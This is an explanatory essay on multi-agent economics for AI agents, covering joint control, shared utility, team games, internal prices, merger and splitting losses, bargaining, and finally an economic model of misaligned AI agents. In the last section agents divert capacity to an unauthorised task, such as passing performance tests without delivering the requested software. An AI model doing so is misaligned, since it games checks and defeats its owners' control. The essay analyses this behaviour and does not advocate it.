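Research on PageRank also helps show whether a controller could compute its best choice for a large group of agents. The number of possible link patterns grows exponentially with the number of optional links, much as the number of joint strategies grew in the pricing game. Fercoq and colleagues nevertheless prove that a computer can find the best pattern in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the web, as long as the choices on one page do not restrict those on another.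 Their method uses the frequency of each move from page to page, much as the formula for V(pair) came from counting the dollars that pass between the agents. They tried their algorithms on about 400,000 pages from New Zealand universities. So if outsiders' spending is fixed, controlling many agents at once need not be a hard computing problem, but it can become one when one agent's choice of links rules out choices for another. Fercoq and colleagues cite a proof that the version with mutually exclusive links is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

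A rule meant to keep a group trading with outsiders would have to specify how much the group must spend outside. *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks* (de Kerchove, Ninove and Van Dooren, 2007) studies a similar rule that sets no amount, requiring only that a surfer be able to reach the rest of the web from every page of a site. The site that maximizes its PageRank under this rule has a single outside link. Its pages form a chain, each linking forward to the next and back to all the earlier ones, and the outside link is on the last page. A surfer can leave only by reaching that page, and may be sent back at almost every step. A controller required only to buy something from outsiders could similarly route its money through a chain of members and let very little out.

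PageRank has another feature that would limit hoarding. At each step, the surfer has a chance, typically 15%, of jumping to a page drawn from a fixed distribution instead of following a link. De Kerchove and colleagues use the expected number of visits to the site before the next jump to find the best links. The equivalent in the money model is a scheme that collects a fixed fraction of all money in each episode and pays it out in fixed proportions, whatever the agents have done. The pair could then keep a dollar only until the next collection, so it would choose as if it were less patient. Collecting 15% has the same effect on its choice as setting γ to 0.85, so full trade would be an equilibrium under joint control only if c were at least 1.85s. In the example, that threshold is 5.55, but c is only 5. The scheme would have to collect at least a third of all money in every episode to make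 full trade an equilibrium.

### An outsider that never buys back

The pair in the example loses by keeping money inside the group because A would otherwise have been a good customer. The outcome is different if the outsider would buy nothing from the group anyway, like the AI agent in Yang and colleagues' example. In that example, the first person gains 100 from the AI but only 5 from the second person, so the first person must be very patient (γ above about 0.975) to keep the money between the two of them.

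That calculation leaves out the second person, who gains 80 from the AI and 100 from the first person. A controller of both people would count those gains. If the first person starts with the money, trade between the two people is worth (5 + 100γ)/(1 − γ²) in total, against 100 from buying once from the AI and losing the money for good. Trading with each other is better if γ is above about 0.6. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 500, but the first person, deciding alone, still buys from the AI and leaves both people without money.

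## Is a shared utility function enough without a common controller?

The theorem on joint control by Cai and colleagues applies whether one player controls both agents or the agents "collaborate to maximize their combined utility". It gives the same equilibrium in both cases. But agents that share a goal and decide separately can each change only their own spending, while a controller can change everyone's at once. This difference matters less than one might expect in the money model, but in some other games the group loses half of its payoff or more when its members decide separately.

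### How much the members have to care about each other

Suppose each member of a group adds λ times every other member's payoff to its own. At λ = 0 it cares only about itself, and at λ = 1 it counts the others in full. As before, A divides its money equally among n members, each member spends everything on A, and the members have nothing to sell each other. Each member's own payoff is c/(2n), so a member that also counts the other n − 1 values full trade at

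c[1 + λ(n − 1)]/(2n)

If it hoards its money instead, it gets d and the others get nothing, and hoarding only part of the money gives a result in between. As long as b is at least 2a, so that A wants to trade, full trade is therefore an equilibrium if

c ≥ 2nd/[1 + λ(n − 1)]

The formula gives the threshold for separate members at λ = 0 and the controller's threshold at λ = 1. If there are two members, with d = 1 and c = 3, a weight of λ = 1/3 is enough, because each member then values full trade at 0.75 + 0.75/3 = 1, the same as it could get by hoarding.

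The table shows the smallest λ that makes full trade an equilibrium.

| Gain per dollar from A | 2 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2.2d | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| c = 3d | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| c = 10d | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The required weight rises with group size but never exceeds 2d/c, because a hoarder in a larger group also harms more members that it cares about. Even weak sharing makes a large difference in a big group. With a hundred members, c has to be about 18 times d if λ = 0.1, and 200 times d if the members care only about themselves.

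Every member must meet the condition. If B2 cares only about itself, c = 3 is too small to keep it buying from A, no matter how much B1 cares about B2.

Stronger sharing also removes the equilibrium in which A trades with B1 and ignores B2. If B2 spends its savings on A in that situation, its payoff falls from 0.33 to zero, but B1's rises from 1 to 1.5. B2 is willing to do this if λ is above two thirds. Between one third and two thirds, full trade and trade with B1 alone are both equilibria, so the group may still end up in the worse one.

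But sharing can also harm the outsider in the same way as a controller. In the earlier example with c = 5 and s = 3, where the members can sell to each other, both members kept trading fully with A because neither gained by leaving alone. If B1 switches to buying from B2, B1's payoff falls from 1.25 to 0.6, but B2's rises from 1.25 to 2 because more money passes through B2, so the pair's total rises from 2.5 to 2.6. B1 therefore switches if λ is above 13/15, or about 0.87. If B2 shares to the same degree, it then gains by buying from B1, and A loses both customers. With full sharing, the members keep trading with A only if c is at least 2s, which is also the controller's condition.

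### Two people and an AI that never buys back

Fully sharing a utility function also works as well as having a common controller in the example of Yang and colleagues, where the first of two people is tempted to buy from an AI that never buys anything in return. The second person prefers to buy from the first whatever the first does, so only the first person's choice is in doubt.

If the first person gives weight λ to the second person's payoff, it values trade between the two people at (5 + 100λγ)/(1 − γ²). This is at least 100, the gain from buying once from the AI, if

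λ ≥ (0.95 − γ²)/γ

At λ = 0 this gives the earlier threshold for γ, about 0.975, and at λ = 1 it gives the controller's threshold, about 0.595. A weight of 0.16 is enough at γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.8 requires 0.39.

At γ = 0.9, the first person gets about 26 from trading with the second person instead of 100 from the AI, while the second person gets about 474 instead of nothing. A weight of 0.16 on the second person's gain is just enough to offset the first person's loss of 74. Yang and colleagues present mutual purchases as an equilibrium when γ is close to 1, which is right for people who each count only their own utility. Two people with a common budget, as in a household or a company, don't need to be nearly so patient.

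### When both agents have to change

Sometimes one agent can fix the problem alone, but sometimes two members of a group have to change their behaviour at once. Suppose B1 and B2 can trade only with each other. Each gains d per dollar it spends on itself and a larger amount, s, per dollar it spends buying from the other, but both now spend only on themselves. If B1 alone starts buying from B2, all of B1's money ends up with B2, which spends it on itself, so in the long run the pair still gets d per dollar. B1 therefore gains nothing by moving first even if it values B2's payoff as much as its own, and it loses if it values B2's payoff less. Both agents may keep spending on themselves indefinitely, while a controller would have each buy from the other and gain s per dollar.

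With full sharing, however, B1 is only indifferent. Its first purchase brings s instead of d, and an agent with a discount factor below 1 counts that gain. B1 then moves first and B2 follows. If sharing is less than full, B1 moves first only if

s > d(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, s must be more than 1.9 times d if λ is 0.9, and more than 5.5 times d if λ is 0.5. A little selfishness is therefore enough to keep the pair from starting to trade.

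Full sharing does so well here because of a standard result about decision problems. In the money model, each member decides only what happens to a dollar while it holds that dollar. If outsiders' spending is fixed and every member discounts the future at the same rate, a plan that no single member can improve is the best plan for the group. Members with fully shared utility can therefore reach the best plan without a controller by improving their spending one at a time.

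The result no longer applies if a member's gain depends on what another member does at the same moment, or if starting to trade has a fixed cost. For example, with s = 3, d = 1, γ = 0.9 and each agent holding half the money, the pair gains 1 in total if B1 moves alone and 20 if both move. If each agent must also pay a one-off cost of 5 before it can buy from the other, perhaps to connect their software, neither will pay it alone, even with fully shared utility. A common controller will pay both costs, 10 in total, to gain 20.

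### A team against an opponent

So far, the members could have solved their problem by agreeing once on what to do, but this is not enough against an opponent who can learn their habits. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies games in which a team with a common payoff faces one adversary with the exact opposite payoff. The team members randomise to stay unpredictable, but each must do so independently.

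Suppose teammates B1 and B2 and an opponent C each secretly choose heads or tails. The team wins 1 if B1 and B2 match each other and differ from C, and otherwise wins nothing. A controller can toss one coin and have both teammates follow it. Whatever C chooses, the team then wins half the time. The controller can't guarantee more, because C can also toss a coin.

Without a common coin, let x be the probability that B1 chooses heads and y the probability that B2 does. The team wins with probability xy if C chooses tails and (1 − x)(1 − y) if C chooses heads. The product of these two probabilities is x(1 − x) times y(1 − y). Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/4. The members can guarantee 1/4 by tossing separate fair coins. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) derives the same two values for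 a version in which all three coins must match.

In one worse equilibrium, B1, B2 and C all choose heads, and the team never wins. Neither member can help by switching to tails alone, because the two would no longer match. The same team with the same goal may therefore win half the time, a quarter of the time or never, depending on how well its members coordinate.

Schulman and Vazirani (2019) write in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* that von Stengel and Koller's main result was that the team's best independent strategies against a worst-case opponent always form part of a Nash equilibrium. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends the existence result to infinite games, where a player might choose any price or spending share within a range. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the strategy sets be compact and convex, and such a range is both if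 it includes its endpoints.

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, worked out how much a team can lose by lacking a common signal. With k teammates who each have m actions, and payoffs between 0 and 1, the best payoff with a common signal is at most m^(k−1) times the best payoff without one. In the coin game this ratio is 2, the largest possible for a game of its size. For five teammates with ten actions each, the ratio could be as high as 10,000.

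The proof shows how the team can limit the loss. One member chooses each action as often as it would under the best plan with a common signal, and the others choose evenly among the actions that the plan ever gives them. In a team of two, a pair of actions that had probability r under the plan now has probability at least r/m. Each additional teammate divides this bound by at most m. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least the same fraction of what it would have won with the signal.

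This is a worst case, and Basilico and colleagues also show that some games involve no loss. They find no such limit on the loss when teammates don't choose their independent strategies together. Even with two teammates and two actions each, the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best independent strategies, as the equilibrium where everyone chooses heads illustrates.

When two teams face each other, the order in which they commit to strategies also matters. In one game from Schulman and Vazirani, every player chooses 0 or 1, and a unanimous team beats a divided one. If both teams are unanimous, one wins when their numbers match and the other wins when they differ. The game is even if each team has a common signal. Without one, a team of ten that must commit first to its probabilities loses 0.998 on average, out of a stake of 1, because members who choose independently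 can't be both unanimous and unpredictable.

These results concern contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as two bidding agents trying to avoid a rival in an auction. They apply less to the trade with A, where both sides can gain. They also depend on C knowing how the members randomise, which is a cautious assumption because a real competitor might not.

Coordination can also make the team's best plan easier to compute. Basilico and colleagues note that a team with a common signal can find this plan by linear programming, a routine method, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of members. Finding the best independent strategies is hard even with a fixed number of players, because the players' probabilities are multiplied together. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial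 Team Games* that even finding one exact Nash equilibrium of a team game is complete for CLS, a class of problems for which nobody knows a generally efficient method.

### Signals and messages

A team can often get a common signal without a controller. Farina describes teammates who meet before the game, put several complete plans in envelopes, pick one envelope at random, and follow the plan inside. They don't have to meet if they can all see the same clock, because each can feed the time into the same random number generator and get the same result.

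The opponent must not be able to compute the same random numbers. Copies of one AI model could easily agree on a clock and a random number generator, but an opponent with access to the same model might predict their choice. The copies would therefore need a secret number in addition to the public time.

An agreement made before the game can't convey what the members learn during it. Two colluding poker players can settle their tactics in advance, but neither knows which cards the other will hold. Farina therefore distinguishes three levels of communication: none, an agreement before play, and private messages during play. A team whose members can exchange messages freely and privately is in effect a single player. In the coin game the members learn nothing during play, so an agreement beforehand gives them everything a controller could.

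Messages would also get B1 and B2 out of the situation where both keep their money, since each would only have to tell the other when to start buying. With fully shared utility, neither has a reason to lie about this. With partial sharing, one of them may agree to trade and then keep the money it receives. If s is 1.5 and d is 1, each agent values trade at 0.75(1 + λ) in the long run and hoarding at 1, so the agreement holds only if λ is at least one third. Without any sharing, s would have to be at least twice d, as in the original two-agent game.

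### Incentives for teams

A designer can also change the agents' payoffs. In the game with the penalty for mismatched actions, the designer could promise to compensate any agent that chooses 1 while the other chooses 0. If the compensation is more than P, each agent does better by choosing 1 whatever the other does. Both then choose 1, so the designer never has to pay.

Similar incentives can replace sharing between selfish members. With two members, d = 1 and c = 3, a member gains 0.25 per episode by hoarding, so charging it more than 0.25 for keeping any of its money would prevent hoarding. The designer must observe the hoarding to impose the charge, which may be difficult if it sees only the group's total output.

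Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses that problem. In his model, a designer observes only a noisy measure of a team's total output and pays each agent a fixed amount plus a share of the measured output. A larger share makes the agents commit more resources, but it also exposes them to more risk, which the designer must compensate them for. Ray assumes that AI agents are somewhat risk-averse, because a very low payment might exhaust an agent's budget and force it to shut down.

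The designer therefore pays less per unit of output than the output is worth, and the agents commit fewer resources than is ideal. Measuring the output also gets harder as the team grows. If the variance of the measurement error rises with the square of the team's size, the best rate of pay is half the value of the output, however noisy the measurement is. The designer responds to extra noise by using a smaller team, and a fourfold increase in the variance halves the best team size. Ray also considers a supervisor agent that spends resources to measure output more precisely, but the designer must then motivate the supervisor too.

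Paying selfish agents for team output gives them a common interest, and in Ray's main model this is enough. Outputs add up, so each agent's best effort doesn't depend on what the others do. The agents can't fail to coordinate, though they may put in too little effort. In a game like the one with the penalty, the agents already want the same thing, so paying them for the team's result would leave both choosing 0.

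### Internal prices

If the members mainly need to divide something scarce, such as computing time, they can trade it among themselves at an internal price. In *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, Ygge and Akkermans (1999) tested this in a simulated building where 100 offices share a supply of cold air. The aim was to keep the difference between actual and desired temperature as equal as possible across the offices.

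An earlier market designed by Huberman and Clearwater did better than a separate thermostat-like controller in each office. Ygge and Akkermans found that its success depended on the offices sharing their temperatures before the auction began. A conventional control scheme given the same information did roughly ten times better than that market. Ygge and Akkermans then designed a market in which each office uses only its own data, and it matched the conventional scheme exactly.

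In the new market, each office tells an auctioneer how much more or less cooling it wants at each price. The auctioneer finds the price at which these changes add up to zero, since the total supply is fixed. Suppose one of two similar offices wants 3 more units of cooling and the other wants 1 more. The average request is 2, so the price rises until each office asks for 2 units less than it originally wanted. The first office gets 1 more unit and the second gives up 1. The price conveys the average request, which is the only information each office needed about the others.

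The match is exact if each office ignores its own effect on the price, its loss grows with the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, and no office is at the limit of what it can receive or give up. Ygge and Akkermans expect the market to remain a close approximation in many practical cases where the last condition fails. They list incentives for offices to report their wishes honestly as a possible improvement. Shared utility would help with this, because an office that counts everyone's comfort equally has no reason to exaggerate its own needs.

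*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents under a central orchestrator, a program that decides which agent handles each step of a task. The model treats each agent as a firm and the orchestrator as the only consumer. Measures of performance, such as quality and speed, have internal prices. In equilibrium, each agent produces the most valuable output it can at those prices, the orchestrator chooses the best way to route tasks within its budget, and supply equals demand.

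Garnier's existence result assumes that each agent's possible outputs form a bounded, convex set. Convexity means that if an agent can deliver two levels of performance, it can also deliver any mixture of them. This is reasonable for an agent that handles thousands of small requests, but not for one whose work is worthless until it is complete. The orchestrator's welfare function must also be continuous and strictly quasi-concave, so the orchestrator prefers a mixture of two equally good routing policies to either one alone.

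The proof has a gap even under these assumptions. It defines a rule that repeatedly adjusts outputs, prices and routing, shows that the rule leaves at least one state unchanged, and asserts that this state is an equilibrium. But the rule moves each agent's output towards demand, not towards the most valuable output at current prices. It also gives every route some probability, whether or not that maximises welfare. The rule can therefore leave a state unchanged even if that state doesn't meet Garnier's own definition of equilibrium.

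The claims that this state is unique and that the system converges to it need the stronger assumption that each round of adjustment brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed percentage. If this condition fails, Garnier suggests making the routing less sensitive to differences between agents, which makes the system more stable but sends more work to the weaker agents.

Neither model removes the need for coordinated changes. An office benefits from cold air whatever its neighbours do, so a single price can guide each office separately. In the game with the penalty, the value of an agent's action depends on what the other agent does, and an agent cannot learn from a price for each action alone whether the other is about to move. Garnier leaves agents that have their own objectives to future work, so the theory covers agents that respond to internal prices as designed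 but not agents that try to manipulate them.

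## Does a controller always gain by joining its agents?

In the money model, joint control could hurt a controller that had no way to promise an outsider that its agents would keep buying. Decades earlier, economists found a similar loss among merging firms in ordinary product markets. The loss can occur even though a controller can always tell its agents to do exactly what they did before, because outsiders know that it may prefer to do something else and adjust their own behavior.

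### Two of three sellers join

Suppose three agents, A, B1 and B2, sell an identical service. Each chooses how many units to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy every unit. At that price, the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units sold. Economists call a Nash equilibrium of this game a Cournot equilibrium.

If the other two sell 6 units between them, an agent that sells q units earns q(6 − q), which is highest when q is 3. So each agent sells 3 units at a margin of 3 and earns 9.

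Now suppose one controller directs both B1 and B2. Their units are identical and cost the same to produce, so only the pair's total output matters to the controller. The market then has two decision-makers, and each sells 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16. The pair earned 18 before, so it loses 2 by joining, while A's profit rises from 9 to 16.

If A kept selling 3 units, the controller would cut the pair's output from 6 units to 4.5, and the pair would earn 20.25. This is the usual gain from joint control, since B1 and B2 no longer push down each other's price. But the higher price makes it worthwhile for A to expand to 4 units, which reduces the pair's profit to 16.

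The controller would like to keep selling 6 units, because A would then sell 3 and the pair would still earn 18. But if A sells 3, the controller does better by cutting back to 4.5. A therefore has no reason to expect it to sell 6, and the quantities 6 and 3 are not an equilibrium.

### How many agents have to join

With n separate sellers, each earns 144/(n + 1)². If m of them join, n − m + 1 decision-makers remain, and the group earns 144/(n − m + 2)². The group therefore gains if

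(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)²

With three sellers and two joining, the left side is 16 and the right side is 18, so the pair loses. If k is the number of outsiders, the condition for any group of two or more simplifies to

m > (k + 1)²

A group facing one outsider breaks even with four members and needs at least five to gain. The table shows how many outsiders a group can face before joining stops being profitable.

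| Agents that join | Most outsiders at which they gain | Group's share of all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 8 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

The result comes from *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980), a U.S. Federal Trade Commission working paper later published in a journal as *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983). The paper shows that with identical sellers, constant unit costs and linear demand, as here, a merger loses money if it includes less than 80% of the sellers. Adding members can increase the loss before reducing it. With twelve sellers, two that join lose a total of 0.7, and seven lose 3.0. The members gain only once ten have joined.

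The outsiders gain more than the group loses. In the three-seller example, total profit rises from 27 to 32, and A's profit rises by more than that increase. A seller may therefore prefer to stay out and let the others merge, even when a merger would be profitable.

Joining does not reduce costs in this model. If running an agent had a fixed cost of more than 2, the controller could gain from joining by shutting down B2 and serving all its customers through B1. Salant and colleagues point out that such savings may be too small to make up for the outsiders' response, but the savings could be large for AI agents that duplicate each other's work.

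Firms do merge in pairs, even in industries with several competitors, so the model must differ from many real markets in some way. Salant and colleagues suggest that some mergers may be mistakes, and they mention historical evidence that many were unprofitable. They also suggest that firms may avoid mergers that would lose money, or that a merged firm may anticipate how its rivals will respond and commit to a larger output.

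The same kind of loss can occur outside product markets. In *Losses Due to Merger*, Cave (1980) gives a game in which B1 and B2 can each compete or cooperate, and an outsider C can stay or leave. If C stays, B1 and B2 get 2 each if both compete and 3 each if both cooperate, but if only one competes, it gets 4. Under separate control they both compete, and C stays because it gets 1 by staying and nothing by leaving.

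A controller of B1 and B2 has them cooperate, since this gives the pair more whatever C does. The controller solves the problem between its two agents, as the owner of both sellers did in the pricing game. But when the pair cooperates, C gets 2 by leaving and only 1 by staying, so C leaves and the pair gets 0 instead of 4.

### Splitting a firm on purpose

The merger result also works in reverse, so a controller can gain by splitting one agent into several. A controller that faces one rival earns 16 with a single agent. If it instead sets up two agents that each maximise their own profit, the market has three sellers and each of the controller's agents earns 9, for a total of 18. With three agents the controller would earn 17.3, and with four it would earn 16, the same as with one.

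In general, a controller earns the most when it has one more independent agent than it has rivals. Suppose a company runs 100 agents and faces nine rivals. It earns about 1.2 whether all 100 agents compete with each other or one controller directs them all. It earns 3.6 if it organises them into ten teams of ten that compete with each other.

Rival firms can also each split into competing units. In *Divisionalization, Franchising, and Divestiture Incentives in Oligopoly*, Baye, Crocker and Ju (1996) study firms that first choose how many units to set up, each at a cost. The units then compete by choosing quantities. In equilibrium, every firm splits. This lowers the firms' profits but raises social welfare, which also counts customers' gains.

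In the present example, suppose two controllers each pay 1 for every agent they run. The table gives the row controller's profit first.

| | Rival runs one agent | Rival runs two agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller runs one agent** | 15, 15 | 8, 16 |
| **Controller runs two agents** | 16, 8 | 9.5, 9.5 |

Each controller earns more with two agents than with one or three, whatever the other does. Both therefore run two agents, and each earns 9.5 instead of the 15 it would earn if both ran one. Customers benefit because the margin falls from 4 to 2.4. Baye and colleagues find that with linear demand and costs, two firms choose the number of units that is best for society. The same is true in this example, where the total gain to customers and controllers, after the cost of running the agents, is 62 with two agents in total, 65.1 with four and 65.0 with five.

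Copying an AI agent may cost very little. If it cost nothing, each controller would always want one more agent than its rival. The market price would fall towards the cost of production as the number of agents grew. A market with many independent agents could then be very competitive even if only two companies owned them all.

### Can a controller leave its AI agents alone?

The gain from splitting depends on the rival believing that the agents are independent. A sells only 3 units because it expects B1 and B2 to sell 6 in total. Once A has committed to 3, the owner of B1 and B2 would gain 2.25 by taking back control and cutting their combined output to 4.5. If A expects this, it sells 4 units, and the owner gets 16, the same as without the split.

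Franchising and divestiture, two of the methods Baye and colleagues consider, can make a unit's independence believable. A franchisee that pays a fixed fee keeps the profit from each additional sale, so it has a reason to sell more. A contract can also keep the parent from interfering. A company that sells a division loses the right to give it orders.

A company can easily instruct an AI agent to maximise the profit of the agent's own account while the company still collects the money. But, like the parent in *Copperweld*, the company can take back control later, and a rival may not see that the instruction has changed. To rule this out, the company would need the arrangement that Salant and colleagues describe, in which executives decide which manager runs which plants and cannot influence the managers afterwards. Most companies that deploy AI agents would want to keep the ability to intervene,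 because it is a basic safeguard.

Selling an agent is harder if the seller can copy it. Suppose the company keeps B1 and sells B2 to a new owner for 9, the profit B2 would earn in a market with three sellers. If the company then sells another copy, there are four sellers and each earns 5.8. The company earns 5.8 from its own agent and can charge up to 5.8 for the new copy, for a total of up to 11.6, whereas its own agent would earn 9 if it sold no more copies. A buyer who foresees this will not pay 9 for B2 without a guarantee against further copies.

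Reputation may help when the same sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose A sells 3 units as long as the controller's two agents have always sold 6 in total, and otherwise returns to 4 for good. Cutting back would raise the controller's profit by 2.25 once and lower it by 2 in every later period, so the controller keeps its agents at 6 units if its discount factor is at least 0.53. Patience makes the controller more trustworthy here, whereas it made the controller less trustworthy in the money model.

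But the same patience would also allow the controller and A to collude. If each sold 3 units, half of what a monopolist would sell, each would earn 18. The controller would earn as much as it does with two independent agents, and A would have good reason to suggest the arrangement because it would earn 18 instead of 9.

A single agent with a fixed, public instruction to sell 6 units would also bring the controller 18, so the result does not require several agents. It depends on A believing that the group will sell more than a joint controller would choose to sell once A's output is fixed. Splitting the group is one way to commit to selling more.

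### When sellers choose prices

Joining is more attractive if sellers set prices and serve everyone who wants to buy. Suppose the three services are similar but not identical, and there are no costs. Each agent's sales are

12 − 2 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (the sum of the other two prices)

When A, B1 and B2 have separate controllers, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32. If one controller directs both B1 and B2, it raises their price to about 4.70, and A raises its price to about 4.17. B1 and B2 then earn about 33.1 each, and A earns about 34.8.

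If A had kept its price at 4, the controller would have charged 4.67 and earned 32.7 from each agent. The rest of the controller's gain comes from A's response. When B1 and B2 charge more, some of their customers switch to A, which can then raise its own price, and this sends some customers back. When sellers choose quantities instead, a cut by one makes the others sell more, which undoes part of the rise in price.

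Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, show that mergers of any size are profitable in this kind of market, and that larger ones bring higher profits. The example fits this pattern, since all three agents would earn 36 each under one controller. A controller in such a market gains nothing by making its agents compete. But A gains more from the merger than B1 or B2 does, so each seller would rather be the one that stays out.

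Real sellers differ more than these three. *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (Nocke and Schutz, 2025) studies mergers between price-setting firms that may each sell many products and differ in any way. The analysis is manageable because, under the kinds of demand it assumes, a firm needs to know only one number about its rivals' prices, much as only the sum of the other prices matters above. A controller whose agents each sell a different product is such a firm.

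Sellers often choose both quantities and prices, so it is not obvious whether a quantity model or a price model applies. In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman analyse sellers who first decide how much to produce and then, once everyone knows these amounts, compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the outcome is the same as if they had only chosen quantities. So if AI agents must reserve computing capacity well before they quote prices, the quantity model may describe them better, even if they change prices daily. If they can add capacity whenever a customer arrives, the price model fits better.

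### Sharing part of the profit

Agents may also decide separately while each gives weight λ to the other's profit. Take two agents that choose quantities and face no outsider, with the same demand as before. If the other agent sells y units, an agent gains from selling more as long as its own output is below [12 − (1 + λ)y]/2. When both do this, each sells

12/(3 + λ)

Each sells 4 units at λ = 0 and 3 at λ = 1, and their combined profit rises from 32 to the monopoly profit of 36. A weight of λ = 1/4 already gives the pair about half of that increase.

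With an outsider, sharing hurts the pair instead. B1 and B2 then sell 6/(2 + λ) units each, and their combined profit is

72(1 + λ)/(2 + λ)²

This is highest at λ = 0 and falls as λ rises. The table compares the pair's combined profit in three markets. The last column uses the demand from the previous example, in which sellers choose prices, so its profit levels are not comparable with those in the other columns.

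| Weight λ | Quantities, no outsider | Quantities, one outsider | Prices, one outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 18 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 36 | 16 | 66.1 |

A designer who wants AI agents to earn as much as possible together would therefore not always give them a common goal. Against a single rival in a quantity market, agents earn the most for their owner when they ignore each other's profit, but only if the rival knows that they do. If the designer secretly reduced λ from 1 to 0, the rival, A, would go on selling 4 units, and the pair would sell 5.3 and earn 14.2 instead of 16.

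### Joining before bargaining

The market models above assume that sellers face anonymous customers. If the participants bargain with each other instead, joining can reduce a group's share because its members then count as one bargainer. Cave considers three people who must agree on how to divide a dollar and get nothing if they fail. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains, gives each of them a third. If two of them bargain as one, the pair gets 1/2 instead of 2/3.

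When n equal bargainers split a dollar, a group of m of them gets m/n of it by bargaining separately and 1/(n − m + 1) by bargaining as one. A controller with 99 of 100 agents would therefore get 99% of the dollar if each agent bargained for itself, and half if the controller bargained for all of them. The advantage of bargaining separately depends on every agent having its own veto, which other participants might refuse to allow once they know who owns the agents.

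Under many rules for dividing a joint gain, players can manipulate the division by merging into one player or splitting into several. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) study both kinds of manipulation in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*.

The Shapley value is another such rule. It pays each participant the amount its arrival adds to what the group can earn, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. In one of Cave's examples, three traders each own one unit of a different good. A trader alone can earn nothing, and any two can earn 1 together. If all three can earn 2 together, two traders who join raise their combined payment from 1.33 to 1.5. If all three can earn 4, joining lowers it from 2.67 to 2.5. In the second case, most of the earnings require all three traders, and a pair that counts as one participant gets half of that part instead of two-thirds.

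The best-known examples of losses from joining in an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own, use a solution concept called the core. A division of the gains is in the core if no group could do better by leaving and trading only among themselves. Cave credits the first examples to Robert Aumann's *Disadvantageous Monopolies* (1973). In one, after the sellers of a good form a monopoly, the core contains only the outcome they would get by competing and another that is strictly worse for them.

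In *Disadvantageous Syndicates*, Postlewaite and Rosenthal (1974) followed with a glove-market example that makes the loss easier to understand. In a small market of this kind, two owners, L1 and L2, have two left gloves each, and three other owners have one right glove each. A matched pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Together the five owners can make three pairs, and one left glove goes unused.

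If everyone acts separately, the right-glove owners get everything. L1 and any one of them can make one pair, and L2 and the other two can make two. In the core, each group gets at least what it can make, and since there are only three pairs in total, neither can get more. The payoffs of L1 and any right-glove owner therefore sum to 1, and the same is true of L2. If each left-glove owner got x, each right-glove owner would get 1 − x, and the five payoffs would sum to 3 − x. They must sum to 3, so x is zero.

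If one controller directs all three right-glove owners, it can make only two pairs with L1 unless L2 also joins, so L2 can claim up to 1 for making the third pair possible. L1 can claim the same. The core contains every division that gives L1 and L2 between 0 and 1 each and the rest to the controller. The controller therefore gets between 1 and 3, whereas its agents were certain of a total of 3 when they acted separately.

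The loss arises because the core treats a group that has joined as a single unit. Two separate right-glove owners could leave with L1 while the third stayed with L2. The controller has to bring all three right gloves to any coalition it joins, so it wastes a glove whenever it deals with only one left-glove owner. A real controller could still send its agents to different partners, which would make this disadvantage much less convincing.

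Other solution concepts give different answers for the same market. The Shapley value gives the right-glove owners 1.70 in total when separate and 1.67 when joined, so joining makes little difference. If the controller could name a price and refuse to bargain, it would get nearly all of the 3. The answer also depends on which side joins. If L1 and L2 come under one controller instead, the core gives them anything from 0 to 3, whereas separately they got nothing.

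Aumann himself doubted that the core captures monopoly power. In a passage that Cave quotes, he argues that the core depends on what a group can guarantee for itself, while a monopolist's power comes from the harm it can do others by refusing to trade.

*Advantageous monopolies* (1977) later narrowed the conditions under which the core produces such losses. It considers one large trader facing many small traders of a single type. If the small traders all receive the same treatment, or all share preferences that do not change with the scale of consumption, then every core outcome is at least as good for the large trader as some competitive outcome. Aumann's example cannot occur under these conditions, because its second outcome is worse for the monopolist than the only competitive one. The paper also gives an example in which the result fails when these conditions do not hold.

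## What happens when one AI provider steers the agents of many firms?

A controller can direct the agents of firms it does not own. If many firms rent their AI from one provider, the provider may steer agents that belong to different owners, and it may want something that none of those owners want. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) analyzes how this could affect wages, output and the risk of a widespread loss. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

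### Agents with a task of their own

The model has a very large number of identical firms. Each firm gives its one unit of AI capacity to an AI agent, which uses a share x of it for an unauthorised task and the rest for useful work. Pinter's example is a software company whose agent can write the software the company wants, or spend computing time on passing performance tests without delivering it. The agent values both the company's expected profit and the score it gets from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't dictate how the agent uses the capacity.

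After the agents have chosen, the firms hire workers. The number of workers in the economy is fixed, so total output depends only on how much useful work the agents do:

Y = T(1 − x)^g

T is a constant, and g is the AI exponent, so a 1% rise in useful AI work raises output by about g%. Workers receive a share ℓ of output, where ℓ is also the labour exponent in the production function, and owners receive the rest.

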